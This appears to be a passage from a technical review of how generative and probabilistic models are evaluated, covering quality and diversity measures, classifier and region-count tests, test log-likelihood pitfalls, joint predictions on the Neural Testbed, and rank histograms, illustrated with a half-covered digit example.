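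Two of the people who developed α-precision later helped to test it. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, compared six pairs of quality and diversity measures in 14 artificial settings where they knew what a good measure should do. Every measure failed many of the checks. β-recall failed both tests of missing clusters, despite its success on MNIST. None of the measures reliably found a large difference in one dimension among many identical ones, probably because the other dimensions dominate the distances between samples. Whether a completed digit is an 8 could be such a difference.

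Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these measures can show that a model is good in absolute terms. In 64 dimensions, for example, the best achievable α-precision was around 0.5 in some of their tests, a value that indicates bad data in fewer dimensions. They accept that artificial settings lack the complexity of real data and that an imperfect measure can be useful. But real data probably combine several of the difficulties they tested one at a time.

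### Likelihood as a filter for bad samples

Since diffusion models sometimes produce bad images, an obvious idea is to discard the ones the model itself considers improbable. Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, tried this with a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They generated 12,000 images and kept 10,000, choosing them in several ways:

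| Images kept | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.31 | 58.9% | 70.7% |
| Highest likelihood | 11.86 | 58.2% | 70.5% |
| Lowest generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 61.3% | 69.6% |
| Highest realism score | 9.76 | 68.0% | 66.3% |

Filtering by likelihood was slightly worse than choosing at random. It favoured simple images with clean backgrounds, whether or not they were good. Even a perfect model would have this problem, because an image's probability depends largely on how predictable its pixels are, and a plain sky is more predictable than a forest.

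Jazbec and colleagues had more success with epistemic uncertainty. They varied the model's parameters slightly, generated an image from the same random noise each time, and measured how much the images differed in another network's feature space. The realism score, which is based on distance from real images, gave better FID and precision but lowered recall more. Part of its advantage comes from selecting images that are close to real ones in the Inception features that FID also uses.

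### Classifiers and counts in random regions

A *classifier two-sample test* compares real and generated samples using a trained classifier instead of a fixed distance. The evaluator trains the classifier on some of the samples to tell real from generated, then measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than 50% except by luck. Otherwise, the best possible accuracy is ½ + D/2, where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Model B gives 3s 29 percentage points too much probability, so the best possible accuracy is 64.5%. The classifier's confidence on individual samples also indicates where the distributions differ. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses the test and recommends it for generative adversarial networks.

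A classifier trained to tell real images from generated ones may have an accuracy near 50% only because it was weak or had too little data. Conversely, it could identify every generated image from a trace of file compression that no user would notice. A model that returns training images can also pass the test if the real samples come from a separate test set and the model rarely returns the same image twice.

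Lemos, Sharief and colleagues (2024), in *PQMass*, propose a test that needs no training. It works as follows:

1. Choose some reference points at random, half from the real samples and half from the generated ones, and set them aside.
2. Assign every remaining sample to its nearest reference point, which divides the space into regions.
3. Count the real and generated samples in each region.
4. Add up (observed − expected)²/expected over all the counts, where the expected counts assume that both sets have the same distribution.

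If the two distributions match, the total over R regions should follow a chi-squared distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom, so its average should be about R − 1. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a total at least as large as the observed one if the distributions match. Lemos and colleagues describe it as an estimate of the probability that the two distributions are the same, but a p-value can't estimate that probability.

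Suppose there are only two regions, one for 3s and one for 8s, and a model generates them equally often. If 100 true completions contain 70 3s and 100 generated ones contain 50, the total is 8.3 and the p-value is 0.004. With 20 true and 20 generated completions in the same proportions, the total is 1.7 and the p-value is 0.20. Sharief and colleagues consider the p-value unsuitable for ranking models because it falls as the number of samples grows, even if the model's error stays the same.

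On MNIST, Lemos and colleagues compared 2,000 generated digits with 2,000 test digits after each pass through the training data, using 100 regions. The total for a diffusion model settled near the ideal value of 99, while the total for a variational autoencoder, whose digits looked worse, stayed higher. Leaving some digit classes out of the training data raised the total for both models. The test used raw pixels rather than features. Adding noise to ImageNet photographs also raised the total, from 96 with no noise to 352 with a noise variance of 0.10.

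PQMass can also reveal memorization when generated samples are compared with the training data, because copies match that data too closely and the total falls below what chance would produce. When Lemos and colleagues replaced some of a model's output with training images, the gap between its totals on training and validation data widened as the share of copies grew. A model that copies could still score near the ideal if it were compared only with a separate test set. PQMass also requires many independent samples and a meaningful measure of distance between them, which is hard to find for text.

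### Validity and diversity of text

*Sampling More, Getting Less* avoids distances by starting from the set V of all valid answers to a prompt. *Validity* is the total probability that the model gives to these answers. *Diversity* measures how evenly the model spreads that probability:

validity = ∑ p(y) over all y in V

diversity = exp(H) / |V|

H is the entropy of the model's distribution after removing invalid answers and rescaling, and |V| is the number of valid answers. The exponential of the entropy is an effective number of answers, which equals n if the model chooses uniformly among n answers. A model that always names Texas when asked for a random US state has a validity of 1 and a diversity of 1/50.

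The paper traces low diversity to two faults in the probabilities for the next token. The first is in their *order*: some invalid tokens rank above valid ones. Common sampling methods keep only the top of the ranking, so they must either exclude some valid tokens or admit some invalid ones. To measure this, the researchers tried many next tokens, had the model complete the text after each, and used another language model to judge whether the result was valid. In one story written by a Qwen3.5 model, precision fell sharply within the few top-ranked tokens, while recall was still rising slowly tens of thousands of places down the ranking.

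Small losses of this kind compound. Suppose that at m positions in a text, keeping out invalid tokens also means discarding a fixed share of the valid continuations. A theorem in the paper states that any cutoff method that produces valid text with probability at least 1 − δ can then reach at most a fraction

(1 − δ)^(−C) · e^(−cm)

of all valid texts, where c and C are positive constants. If each of 20 positions loses 10% of the valid continuations, for instance, only 12% of them remain.

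The second fault is the shape of the distribution. The probabilities fall steeply over the first few tokens, and a long tail of valid and invalid tokens follows. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that flattens the distribution, makes rare valid tokens more likely but also moves much probability to the invalid tail. A second theorem, which assumes that each token in the ranking is less likely than the one before by a constant factor, shows that this shape limits diversity even if the order is perfect. With a factor of ten and two valid tokens at each step, one step has a validity of 0.99 and a diversity of 0.68, but ten steps together have a validity of 0.90 and a diversity of only 0.02. As the required validity approaches 1, the first token takes nearly all the probability, so each step with more than one valid token at least halves diversity.

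The experiments covered 14 language models. Among nine sizes of Qwen-3, Llama-3 and Olmo-3 models, larger ones had only slightly better order, and their recall remained low with precision fixed at 0.8. Those results are averages over just three prompts and positions. When a model had to produce random digits, a task where every valid sequence is known, the trade-off between validity and diversity was worse for longer sequences.

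In another test, the researchers told a cutoff method how many tokens were valid at each step, but not which ones. For random US states, this was enough for Llama-3.1-8B to reach perfect validity and diversity, so the model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and the ordinary methods had failed only to find where to cut. It was not enough for random digits, which suggests that the model also ranked some invalid tokens above valid ones.

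### Correct variety with wrong frequencies

The diversity formula assumes that all valid answers are equally desirable. That suits a request for random digits, but it conflicts with calibration wherever some answers really are more common than others. The table gives exact values for the half-covered digit, with 3 and 8 as the valid completions, and adds two new models that draw nothing else:

| | Precision and validity | Recall | Diversity | Best classifier accuracy |
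|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (70% 3s, the truth) | 100% | 100% | 0.92 | 50% |
| Model B (99% 3s) | 100% | 100% | 0.53 | 64.5% |
| Model C (99% noise) | 1% | 100% | 0.92 | 99.5% |
| Model D (ignores the context) | 20% | 100% | 1.00 | 90% |
| Even model (50% 3s) | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 60% |
| Reversed model (30% 3s) | 100% | 100% | 0.92 | 70% |

The even model has a diversity of 1.00 and the true distribution only 0.92, so someone who tuned a correct model for maximum diversity would make its probabilities wrong by 20 percentage points. Aiming for 0.92 would not help either, because the reversed model has the same validity and diversity as the truth but gives 8s a probability of 70% when they occur 30% of the time. Entropy doesn't depend on which digit has which probability. Validity and diversity describe B and C well, and they show that noise is C's only fault, but they can't establish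 that a model is calibrated.

### Many contexts in one pool

Of the measures in the table, only classifier accuracy singles out Model A, but it needs many true completions of the same visible half. Real data usually contain only one, so evaluators pool completions from many contexts, and errors can cancel. Suppose a second visible half is equally common and turns out to be a 3 in 30% of cases and an 8 in 70%, the reverse of the first. A model that swaps the two sets of probabilities is wrong by 40 percentage points in both contexts, but its pooled completions are half 3s and half 8s, the same as the real ones. Model D also passes when completions are pooled, because its overall mix of digits is right.

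Keeping each completion paired with its context makes the comparison stricter. A classifier that receives both halves of the image could detect the swap, as well as D's mismatched strokes. But the test still produces only one result for all contexts combined. PQMass has the same limitation, which is partly why Sharief and colleagues developed MIRA, a method that needs only one true outcome per context. If a model is completely wrong in 1% of contexts and perfect in the rest, even the best classifier is only 50.5% accurate, and the evaluator would need about 40,000 test items for the excess over 50% to equal two standard errors.

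## Posterior accuracy and joint predictions

Two models can make the same prediction for every individual case and still differ in how much they have learned. In the example of the half-covered digit, a 70% forecast for a 3 could come from a model in which the share of 3s is exactly 0.7, or from one that assigns equal probability to shares of 0.9 and 0.5. The label of another such digit would change only the second model's forecast. Both models have the same log loss when scored on one digit at a time. Researchers nevertheless often use held-out likelihood to judge how accurately a method has computed a posterior distribution.

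### A better score from a worse posterior

Exact posteriors usually take too much computation, so people approximate them. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, show that a worse approximation can have a better held-out likelihood. They drew 100 points from a line with slope 1 and added noise with variance 1 + ln(1 + eˣ), which grows with x. They fitted a straight line with a constant noise variance of 1, so the model was misspecified. Variational inference, which picks the closest distribution from a simple family, matched the exact posterior almost perfectly. They widened this approximation in steps and scored each version on 10,000 new points. Each step moved it further from the exact posterior but raised its held-out likelihood.

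Under the exact posterior, the 95% interval for the slope is [0.63, 1.07], so an analyst would correctly conclude that y rises with x. Under the approximation with the best test likelihood, the interval widens to [−0.29, 1.99], which includes zero, so the analyst could not draw that conclusion.

The score improved because uncertainty about the line compensated for the model's underestimate of the noise. The true noise variance averages about 1.81, but the model uses 1. Uncertainty about the slope and intercept adds to the variance of each prediction, by about 0.02 on average under the exact posterior and about 0.68 under the widest approximation. The widest approximation therefore has a total variance of about 1.68, much closer to 1.81, but only because it greatly overstates the uncertainty about the slope.

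Test likelihood reflects how close a predictive distribution is to the process that produced the data, not how close it is to the exact posterior predictive or how close the approximate posterior is to the exact posterior. If the model is misspecified, the exact posterior predictive may be far from the process that produced the data, and an approximation can then get closer to that process by moving away from the exact posterior predictive.

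Nobody would widen a good approximation on purpose, so Deshpande and colleagues also tested SWAG, an off-the-shelf method. SWAG keeps training running near the best solution and fits a Gaussian to the solutions it passes through. The model was again a straight line, fitted to 500 points scattered around the parabola y = x² − 2x − 1. Of the five learning rates they tried, which control the size of the training steps, the largest gave the best test likelihood and the worst approximation. At that rate, SWAG's interval for the slope was [−4.46, 0.74], whereas the exact interval was [−1.96, −1.79]. An analyst who tuned SWAG on test likelihood therefore could not conclude that the slope was negative.

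The exact interval in this example is not trustworthy either. It excludes −2, the slope of the straight line that best fits the process. The interval is too narrow because the model assumes a noise variance of 0.5, while the variance around the best line is 2.5. Matching the exact posterior is a sensible goal only if one trusts the model. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that many arguments for basing decisions on the exact posterior assume a correct model, and they accept test likelihood as a measure when the aim is prediction.

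The effect can also occur when the model is correct, as in a third example with only ten data points. Moderately widened approximations again scored better than the exact posterior, by more than sampling error, and the score fell only with further widening. With so little data, the exact posterior can lie some way from the true values, and a wider distribution puts more probability near them. This was more likely than usual here because the slope and intercept tend to be similar under the prior, but the true values were −2 and −1. Only about 2.5% of draws from the prior are as extreme.

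This is consistent with the standard result that the posterior predictive distribution has the best expected log loss of any forecast based on the same data. *JUCAL* (2026) uses that result to justify log loss. The expectation averages over all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Another distribution can do better for one particular truth, and an evaluator with real data has only one truth. In a well-specified model, the discrepancy should disappear as the data grow, because the posterior concentrates around the true values.

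An approximate posterior can also score a higher test likelihood because it is too narrow. In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) fitted neural networks to a smooth curve with no training data in the middle. They treated Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, as exact. It gave wide uncertainty in the gap and had an average test log-likelihood of −0.42. Probabilistic backpropagation, a faster approximation, was far too confident in the gap but scored −0.25, because the curve happened to pass close to its predictions. On a second curve, which varied more where data were sparse, probabilistic backpropagation scored −106.78 and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo −1.40. Yao and colleagues conclude that test likelihood may be a good way to choose a model, but that it does not distinguish a bad model from a bad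 approximation.

A model with a better test likelihood can also make less accurate point predictions. In one of Deshpande and colleagues' examples, a model with the right regression line but the wrong shape of noise distribution had a root-mean-square error of 1.000 and a log-likelihood of −1.420. A model with the right shape but a slightly wrong line had a larger error, 1.025, but a better log-likelihood, −1.389. In another example, a model that predicted the mean well but overestimated the noise variance had a worse likelihood than its competitor, even though its error was about half as large (0.355 against 0.737).

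### Two coins

Scoring several outcomes together can reveal differences between models that scoring one outcome misses. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two coins. One is fair, and the other is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails. A model of either coin gives heads a probability of 50% on one flip.

The models differ in their *joint prediction*, a single probability for several outcomes together. For two flips, the fair-coin model gives each of the four sequences 25%. The trick-coin model gives 50% to two heads, 50% to two tails and nothing to the mixed sequences. If someone throws the trick coin, the losses in nats are:

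| | 1 flip | 2 flips | 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-coin model | 0.693 | 1.386 | 6.931 |
| Trick-coin model | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

If someone flips the fair coin instead, the trick-coin model's loss becomes infinite as soon as both faces appear. That happens within two flips half the time and within ten flips 99.8% of the time.

By the chain rule, the joint loss is the sum of the losses on the individual flips when the model predicts each flip given the earlier ones. The trick-coin model has a loss of 0.693 nats on the first flip and zero on the rest. Joint loss is therefore lower for a model that learns the right amount from each outcome. A language model's loss on a whole document is already a joint loss over the document's tokens.

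Two half-covered digits with the same visible half are both 3s with probability 0.49 if the share of 3s is exactly 0.7. If the share is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, that probability is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. The difference of 0.04 equals the epistemic part of the variance.

*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) makes the same point about models that learn from examples in their input. Predictions many steps ahead separate epistemic variance from noise. When n future outcomes are averaged, the variance due to noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so only the epistemic variance remains as n grows. According to the paper, research on these models has mostly focused on one-step-ahead predictions.

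### The order-τ loss

Osband and colleagues turned this idea into a benchmark. They call the process that produces the labels the *environment*, and define the order-τ KL loss as

d_τ = E[ ln ( P(y₁, …, y_τ | environment) / P̂(y₁, …, y_τ) ) ]

The numerator is the probability of τ test labels for someone who knows the environment, and P̂ is the model's joint prediction. The expectation averages over environments, training sets and test inputs. At τ = 1 this is the ordinary divergence for single predictions. To compute P̂ for a method that represents its uncertainty with M sampled networks, the evaluator multiplies first and averages second:

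P̂(y₁, …, y_τ) = (1/M) ∑ₘ ∏ₜ pₘ(yₜ | xₜ)

Averaging the networks' predictions before multiplying would treat the outcomes as independent and turn the trick coin into the fair one.

In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) use the exact posterior predictive as the baseline instead of the environment. This subtracts the same amount from every method's loss, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner scores zero and the ranking doesn't change. They show that, under certain technical conditions, the adjusted loss converges as τ grows to the divergence between the exact posterior over environments and the approximate one. In the limit, joint loss therefore measures how close the approximate posterior is to the exact one, which people had wrongly hoped to learn from single predictions.

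That result assumes that the environment is drawn from the prior, so it does not cover Deshpande and colleagues' misspecified lines. When an evaluator scores very many test points jointly, an approximation's score depends mainly on how much probability density it puts on the best-fitting parameters. If we treat the reported intervals as Gaussian and look only at the slope, the exact posterior in the first example has a density of about 1.5 at the true slope, against 0.7 for the widened approximation. In the parabola example, the exact posterior misses the best slope and has a density of 0.14 there, against 0.30 for SWAG. Joint likelihood would correct the first ranking, but it would still rank a poor approximation above an exact posterior that is concentrated around the wrong slope.

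### Results on the Neural Testbed

The Neural Testbed generated random classification problems with two-dimensional inputs and two classes. A random neural network set the class probabilities, so the evaluators knew the right answer. They varied the amount of noise and used training sets of 1 to 1,000 points. After tuning, the methods had these losses:

| Method | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by backprop (variational) | 0.129 | 1.375 |
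| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic gradient MCMC | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods performed almost identically on single predictions. On joint predictions of ten outcomes, three popular ways of representing uncertainty did no better than a single network without any such representation. Ordinary calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, also did not reveal how the methods differed on joint predictions. It was 0.078 for the single network and 0.082 for stochastic gradient MCMC, a sampling method that would approach the exact posterior given unlimited computation.

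Both kinds of ensemble train several networks from different random starting points. The better one also adds a fixed random function to each network, and this accounts for its advantage. Training can't change the function, so the networks continue to disagree where there is little data. The benefit was largest with small training sets and grew with τ.

The gap also appeared on photographs. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) added an "epinet", a small network with a random input, to an ordinary image classifier. The predictions change with the random input, and this variation represents epistemic uncertainty. On ImageNet, the loss on single images barely changed, but the joint loss was lower than that of an ensemble of 100 networks, and the model had fewer parameters than two of those networks.

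### Why decisions depend on joint predictions

Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two films out of four to a viewer who is equally likely to be one of two types. Each of the first two films is almost certain to please a different type and displease the other, so each has a 50% chance overall. Each of the other two pleases a different type 73% of the time and the other type 50% of the time, or about 62% overall. Choosing these two, which have the best individual chances, leaves a 13.5% risk that the viewer likes neither, while choosing the first two almost guarantees that the viewer likes one.

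Joint predictions matter even more when early choices affect what a decision-maker learns. In a *bandit* problem, someone chooses repeatedly among actions with uncertain payoffs. Suppose each action flips a different coin and heads pays 1. One is a trick coin that always lands on the same side, equally likely to be heads or tails, and the rest are fair. The best strategy is to try the trick coin first, then keep it if it lands heads and switch to a fair coin otherwise. This earns an average of 0.75 per flip in the long run, compared with 0.5 from fair coins alone. But predictions of single flips give every coin a 50% chance of heads, so they offer no reason to try the trick coin. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) points out that joint predictions for just two flips of each coin are enough to identify it.

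Wen and colleagues also prove a general bound for rewards that lie between 0 and 1 and depend on τ outcomes. Choosing the action that looks best under the model, rather than the truly best action, lowers expected reward by at most √(2d_τ), where d_τ is the model's divergence from the exact posterior predictive. A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore lowers expected reward by at most 0.2. At 0.5 nats the bound reaches 1, so it holds trivially. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, so this bound too is useful only if the divergence is very small.

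The Neural Testbed tested the methods on harder problems, in which they had to choose among 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers, over 50,000 steps. They used Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis from the approximate posterior and takes the action that is best under it. *Regret*, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action, correlated strongly with the order-10 loss on the benchmark but not significantly with the order-1 loss. The link also held for other kinds of random network. The 2023 paper on Thompson sampling found a similar relationship in reinforcement learning tasks, where actions also change the situation.

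This evidence is persuasive but narrow. It covers a handful of methods on artificial problems and excludes stochastic gradient MCMC, which was too slow. Theory also doesn't explain why ten outcomes were enough. Wen and colleagues' bound on regret in a simpler bandit problem with K actions includes a term of K/√(2τ) per step. With 1,000 actions and τ = 10, that term is about 224, while the maximum possible regret per step is 1.

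Joint predictions also matter to someone who only makes one prediction at a time. Wen and colleagues prove that if a system updates itself after each observation and keeps predicting nearly as well as possible, its parameters must retain almost all the information in past data about future outcomes jointly. Otherwise the system could not update by the right amount after the next observation.

### Outcomes with nothing in common

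A joint score adds information only if knowing one outcome helps predict another. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier objection that, in practice, joint likelihood reveals little that single predictions do not. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can happen, using the example of a bag of 1,000 coins with different unknown biases. If each flip uses a coin drawn at random, ten flips include the same coin twice only about 4% of the time, so a model that treats every flip as fair and independent scores almost as well as an exact Bayesian model. In logistic regression with five or more inputs, even scoring 10,000 outcomes jointly did not separate the best model from an uninformed one by a factor of two.

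Their remedy, *dyadic sampling*, picks two inputs at random and draws all ten test inputs from those two, which guarantees repeats. Using a single input would be simpler, but it would give a perfect score to a model that wrongly assumes all coins share one bias, a mistake that two inputs expose. Osband and colleagues concede that a model could still do well on pairs of inputs and badly on larger groups. Other papers have adopted the method; for example, *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) uses it with τ = 10 to evaluate uncertainty estimates for deciding which data to label next.

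Repeated inputs bring back the problem of having only one true completion per context. A simulation can draw a fresh label for each repeat, but a dataset with one label per image can only reuse it. Reusing labels does little harm in standard image classification, where, as *Epistemic Neural Networks* notes, identical images almost always get the same label. With half-covered digits it would be seriously misleading. Suppose a given visible half belongs to a 3 70% of the time and to an 8 30% of the time, and an evaluator counts each recorded digit twice. The correct model treats two digits with the same visible half as independent, and its average loss would be 1.222 nats. A model that gives the same probabilities but wrongly assumes that the visible half determines the digit would have an average loss of only 0.611. In reality, 42% of pairs with that visible half contain one 3 and one 8, and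 the second model's loss on those is infinite.

The alternative is to collect several answers per context. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) defines a series of calibration standards, one for each number k of independent labels per input. An evaluator checks whether the model's probabilities for groups of k labels match their frequencies. This is ordinary calibration when k = 1, and it becomes a test of the model's whole distribution over hypotheses as k grows.

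Joint predictions are useful even for pairs of outcomes. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains a model to predict one expert's answer after seeing another's. If the model has the right probabilities, the first answer should not change its prediction for the second. In the digit example, seeing one 3 would raise the predicted probability that the next digit is a 3 from 70% to about 76% if the share of 3s might be 0.9 or 0.5, but would leave it at 70% if the share were known to be 0.7. The paper proves that calibrated predictions for pairs yield confidence intervals for the true probabilities.

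Joint predictions can express only the uncertainty that a model's own hypotheses contain. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) show in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* that the usual entropy measure of epistemic uncertainty for an ensemble of M networks cannot exceed ln M, or 1.61 nats for five networks. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on a mixture that included pictures of house numbers. Epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher for the unfamiliar pictures than for the familiar ones. If every network makes the same confident mistake, their joint prediction is also confident. They propose modeling the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which is a different sense of "joint".

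### When missing knowledge looks like noise

In *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance*, Sharma, Shetty and colleagues (October 2026) show how ordinary training can make a generative model's epistemic uncertainty look like aleatoric uncertainty. They studied flow-matching models, which learn a velocity for every point and follow these velocities to gradually turn random noise into a sample that fits the context. In one test, the correct output was a rapidly oscillating function of the context, with little noise. An ordinary regression network stopped early in training predicted a smoothed curve. A flow model stopped early also had a smoothed average, but its samples spread over the range of the oscillations it had not learned.

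Smoothing caused the excess variance, whether it came from early stopping or from either of two explicit penalties on complexity. Across the functions and methods tested, the excess variance correlated at 0.85 with the squared error of the model's average, and both fell as smoothing decreased.

Their theory describes an idealized model whose distribution for one context is a mixture of the true distributions for nearby contexts. It shows that, on average over contexts,

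learned variance ≥ true variance + (error of the learned mean)²

For instance, suppose the correct output is +1 in half of the nearby contexts and −1 in the other half, with no noise. A model that mixes these contexts predicts a mean of 0, which is wrong by 1 everywhere, and a variance of 1, when the true variance is 0. The theory does not cover arbitrary neural networks, but the experiments mostly agree with it.

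This extra spread helps coverage. The flow models' prediction sets had roughly the stated coverage in simulated control tasks, predictions of how cells respond to perturbation, and robot control. Once the models began to overfit, coverage on new data fell. On the artificial function, four standard methods, including ensembles and dropout, had similar error but much worse calibration. They spread their predictions around the smoothed average, whereas the flow put more probability near the peaks and troughs, where the true values were.

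We would expect a mixture over contexts to have good average coverage. If the smoothing were complete, the model would return the long-run distribution in every context, as Model D does, and would be perfectly calibrated on average. Sharma and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from the learned distribution alone how much of the spread is real noise, which matters to a scientist deciding whether to collect more data.

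Two outcomes from the same context would help to separate them. If there is little noise, the real outcomes nearly coincide, while two independent samples from the underfitted model are often far apart. Single-outcome likelihood penalizes the model's excess spread once, while joint likelihood penalizes it again for each further outcome. A model that represented the same uncertainty as epistemic would lose likelihood mainly on the first outcome.

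Joint likelihood fixes a real defect of scoring outcomes one at a time, but it is still a likelihood. Evaluators with real data can still only compare models, and the Neural Testbed could report divergences only because its designers had built the environments. The penalty for producing noise can also remain small. Model C draws fresh noise for each completion, so on ten completions of the same digit it would lose an extra 4.61 nats ten times. But a model that gives 99% probability to all ten being noise and 1% to the correct joint distribution loses at most 4.61 nats in total, or 0.46 per completion, even though the first completion it returns is noise 99 times in 100.

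## Ranks, intervals and scoring rules computed from samples

Many image generators cannot compute the probabilities that single and joint likelihoods require. An evaluator can still test calibration from samples alone by summarizing each completion with one number, such as the amount of ink in the hidden half of a digit or the total energy in a dead part of a particle detector. Each context needs only one true outcome, because the evaluator pools results across many contexts.

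### The rank of the truth

A forecast of a number has a cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the stated probability of a value no greater than x. The *probability integral transform* (PIT) is F evaluated at the outcome. If the forecast is correct and continuous, the PIT is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because the outcome falls below the forecast's 10% point 10% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. A histogram of PIT values from many forecasts should therefore be flat.

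Samples give the same information more coarsely. The evaluator draws M completions, computes the number for each, and finds the rank of the true value among them. If the model is correct, the true value is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places. With 19 draws, it should fall below all of them 5% of the time. Counts of black pixels often tie, so the evaluator orders tied values at random. According to Gneiting and colleagues, three groups of weather researchers proposed this check independently in 1996 and 1997. Meteorologists call a chart of these ranks a *rank histogram*.

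The shape of the histogram suggests what is wrong. These are the shares of outcomes in different parts of it when both the forecast and the truth are normal distributions:

| Forecast | Lowest tenth | Middle fifth | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Half the true standard deviation | 26% | 10% | 26% | U |
| Twice the true standard deviation | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Dome |
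| Too low by one standard deviation | 1% | 12% | 39% | Slope |

A U shape usually means overconfidence, but *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns that it can also come from forecasts that are centred too high in some circumstances and too low in others. Suppose a forecaster states the right spread but centres each forecast one standard deviation too high or too low, at random. The lowest and highest tenths of the forecast distribution then each contain 20% of the outcomes instead of 10%. Widening these forecasts would flatten the histogram without correcting where they are centred. The paper also notes that errors in the recorded outcomes distort the shape, and that a significance test requires cases far enough apart to be independent.

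In the half-covered digit example, if an 8 has more ink in the hidden half than a 3, every true 8 ranks near the top of the overconfident Model B's samples, because Model B draws almost only 3s. The highest tenth of its rank histogram then contains 36% of the outcomes, and each of the other tenths contains about 7%. Model C's noise is half black, which is more ink than any digit has, so the true digit almost always ranks near the bottom. If the noise happened to have a realistic amount of ink, this test would not detect it at all.

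### Interval coverage

An evaluator can also measure the coverage of a model's intervals. If a model predicts a standard deviation of 1 when the true standard deviation is 2, its 95% interval extends 1.96 to each side of the centre. That is only 0.98 true standard deviations, so the interval contains the outcome 67% of the time.

The PIT histogram already shows interval coverage, since the coverage of a central 90% interval is the share of PIT values between 0.05 and 0.95. Coverage at a single level is less informative than the full histogram, because a 90% interval can have the right coverage even if every miss is on the same side. Haußmann and colleagues also point out that a model can have correct coverage at one level and not at others.

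Intervals computed from a limited number of draws are slightly too narrow. For a perfect model, the range from the smallest to the largest of M draws contains the truth with probability (M − 1)/(M + 1), which is 90% for 19 draws. But if software computes a 90% interval from the 5% and 95% points of 50 draws, using the usual interpolation, the interval contains the truth only about 86% of the time. An evaluator who did not allow for this would call a perfect model overconfident.

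### Simulation-based calibration

Scientists often want to infer a simulator's parameters from data. The simulator can generate as many test cases with known parameters as computing time allows, and *simulation-based calibration* uses these cases to check methods for computing posterior distributions. In the procedure described by Thiele (2026) in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, the evaluator draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data with it, runs the method on those data to get posterior samples, and ranks the true parameter among them. Over many repetitions, the ranks should be uniformly distributed.

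For example, let a parameter have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the data be one measurement x with noise of variance 1. The exact posterior has mean x/2 and variance 1/2. A faulty method that counts the measurement twice gives a mean of 2x/3 and a variance of 1/3. The variance of its actual errors is 5/9, so its rank histogram is U-shaped and its 95% intervals contain the parameter only 87% of the time.

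Thiele stresses that this test checks only the inference method. The test data come from the simulator, so the ranks can be uniform even if the simulator describes the world badly. The test also covers only one parameter at a time, but other ways of ranking, such as by distance from a random point, extend it to many dimensions. All these versions work because no strategy can pick out the true value more often than chance when it is hidden among samples from a correct posterior.

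A method that ignores the data and always returns the prior also passes. In the example, the true parameter and the method's samples would all come from the same normal distribution.

### A flat histogram from a model that ignores the context

Model D ignores the visible half of the image, but over many images its completions have the same distribution of ink as the real ones. So its rank histogram is flat and its intervals have the right coverage at every level.

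Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the simulated weather described earlier, where each day's outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1. They added two forecasters who see μ but misuse it. The "unfocused" forecaster mixes the correct forecast equally with a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random. The other, which they take from the meteorologist Hamill, randomly shifts the correct forecast up by 0.5, shifts it down by 0.5, or raises its variance to 1.69. Over 10,000 days, all four PIT histograms looked flat:

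| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

Hamill's forecaster never issues a correct forecast, but its errors nearly cancel, so the cumulative distribution of its PIT values differs from the uniform one by at most 0.32 percentage points.

The interval widths, however, do identify the ideal forecaster, which is why the maxim is to maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration must come first because anyone can make a forecast sharper by understating its spread.

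But the maxim can fail if a flat histogram is the only test of calibration, as this example of a general construction by Gneiting and colleagues shows. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 on odd days and 0.25 on even days. A forecaster states an equal mixture of two normal distributions each day, with standard deviations 1 and 0.5 on odd days and 0.5 and 0.25 on even days. The odd-day forecasts are too narrow and the even-day forecasts too wide, but the combined histogram is exactly flat. The forecasts have an average variance of 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the true distributions, so they are calibrated by this test and also sharper than the ideal forecasts.

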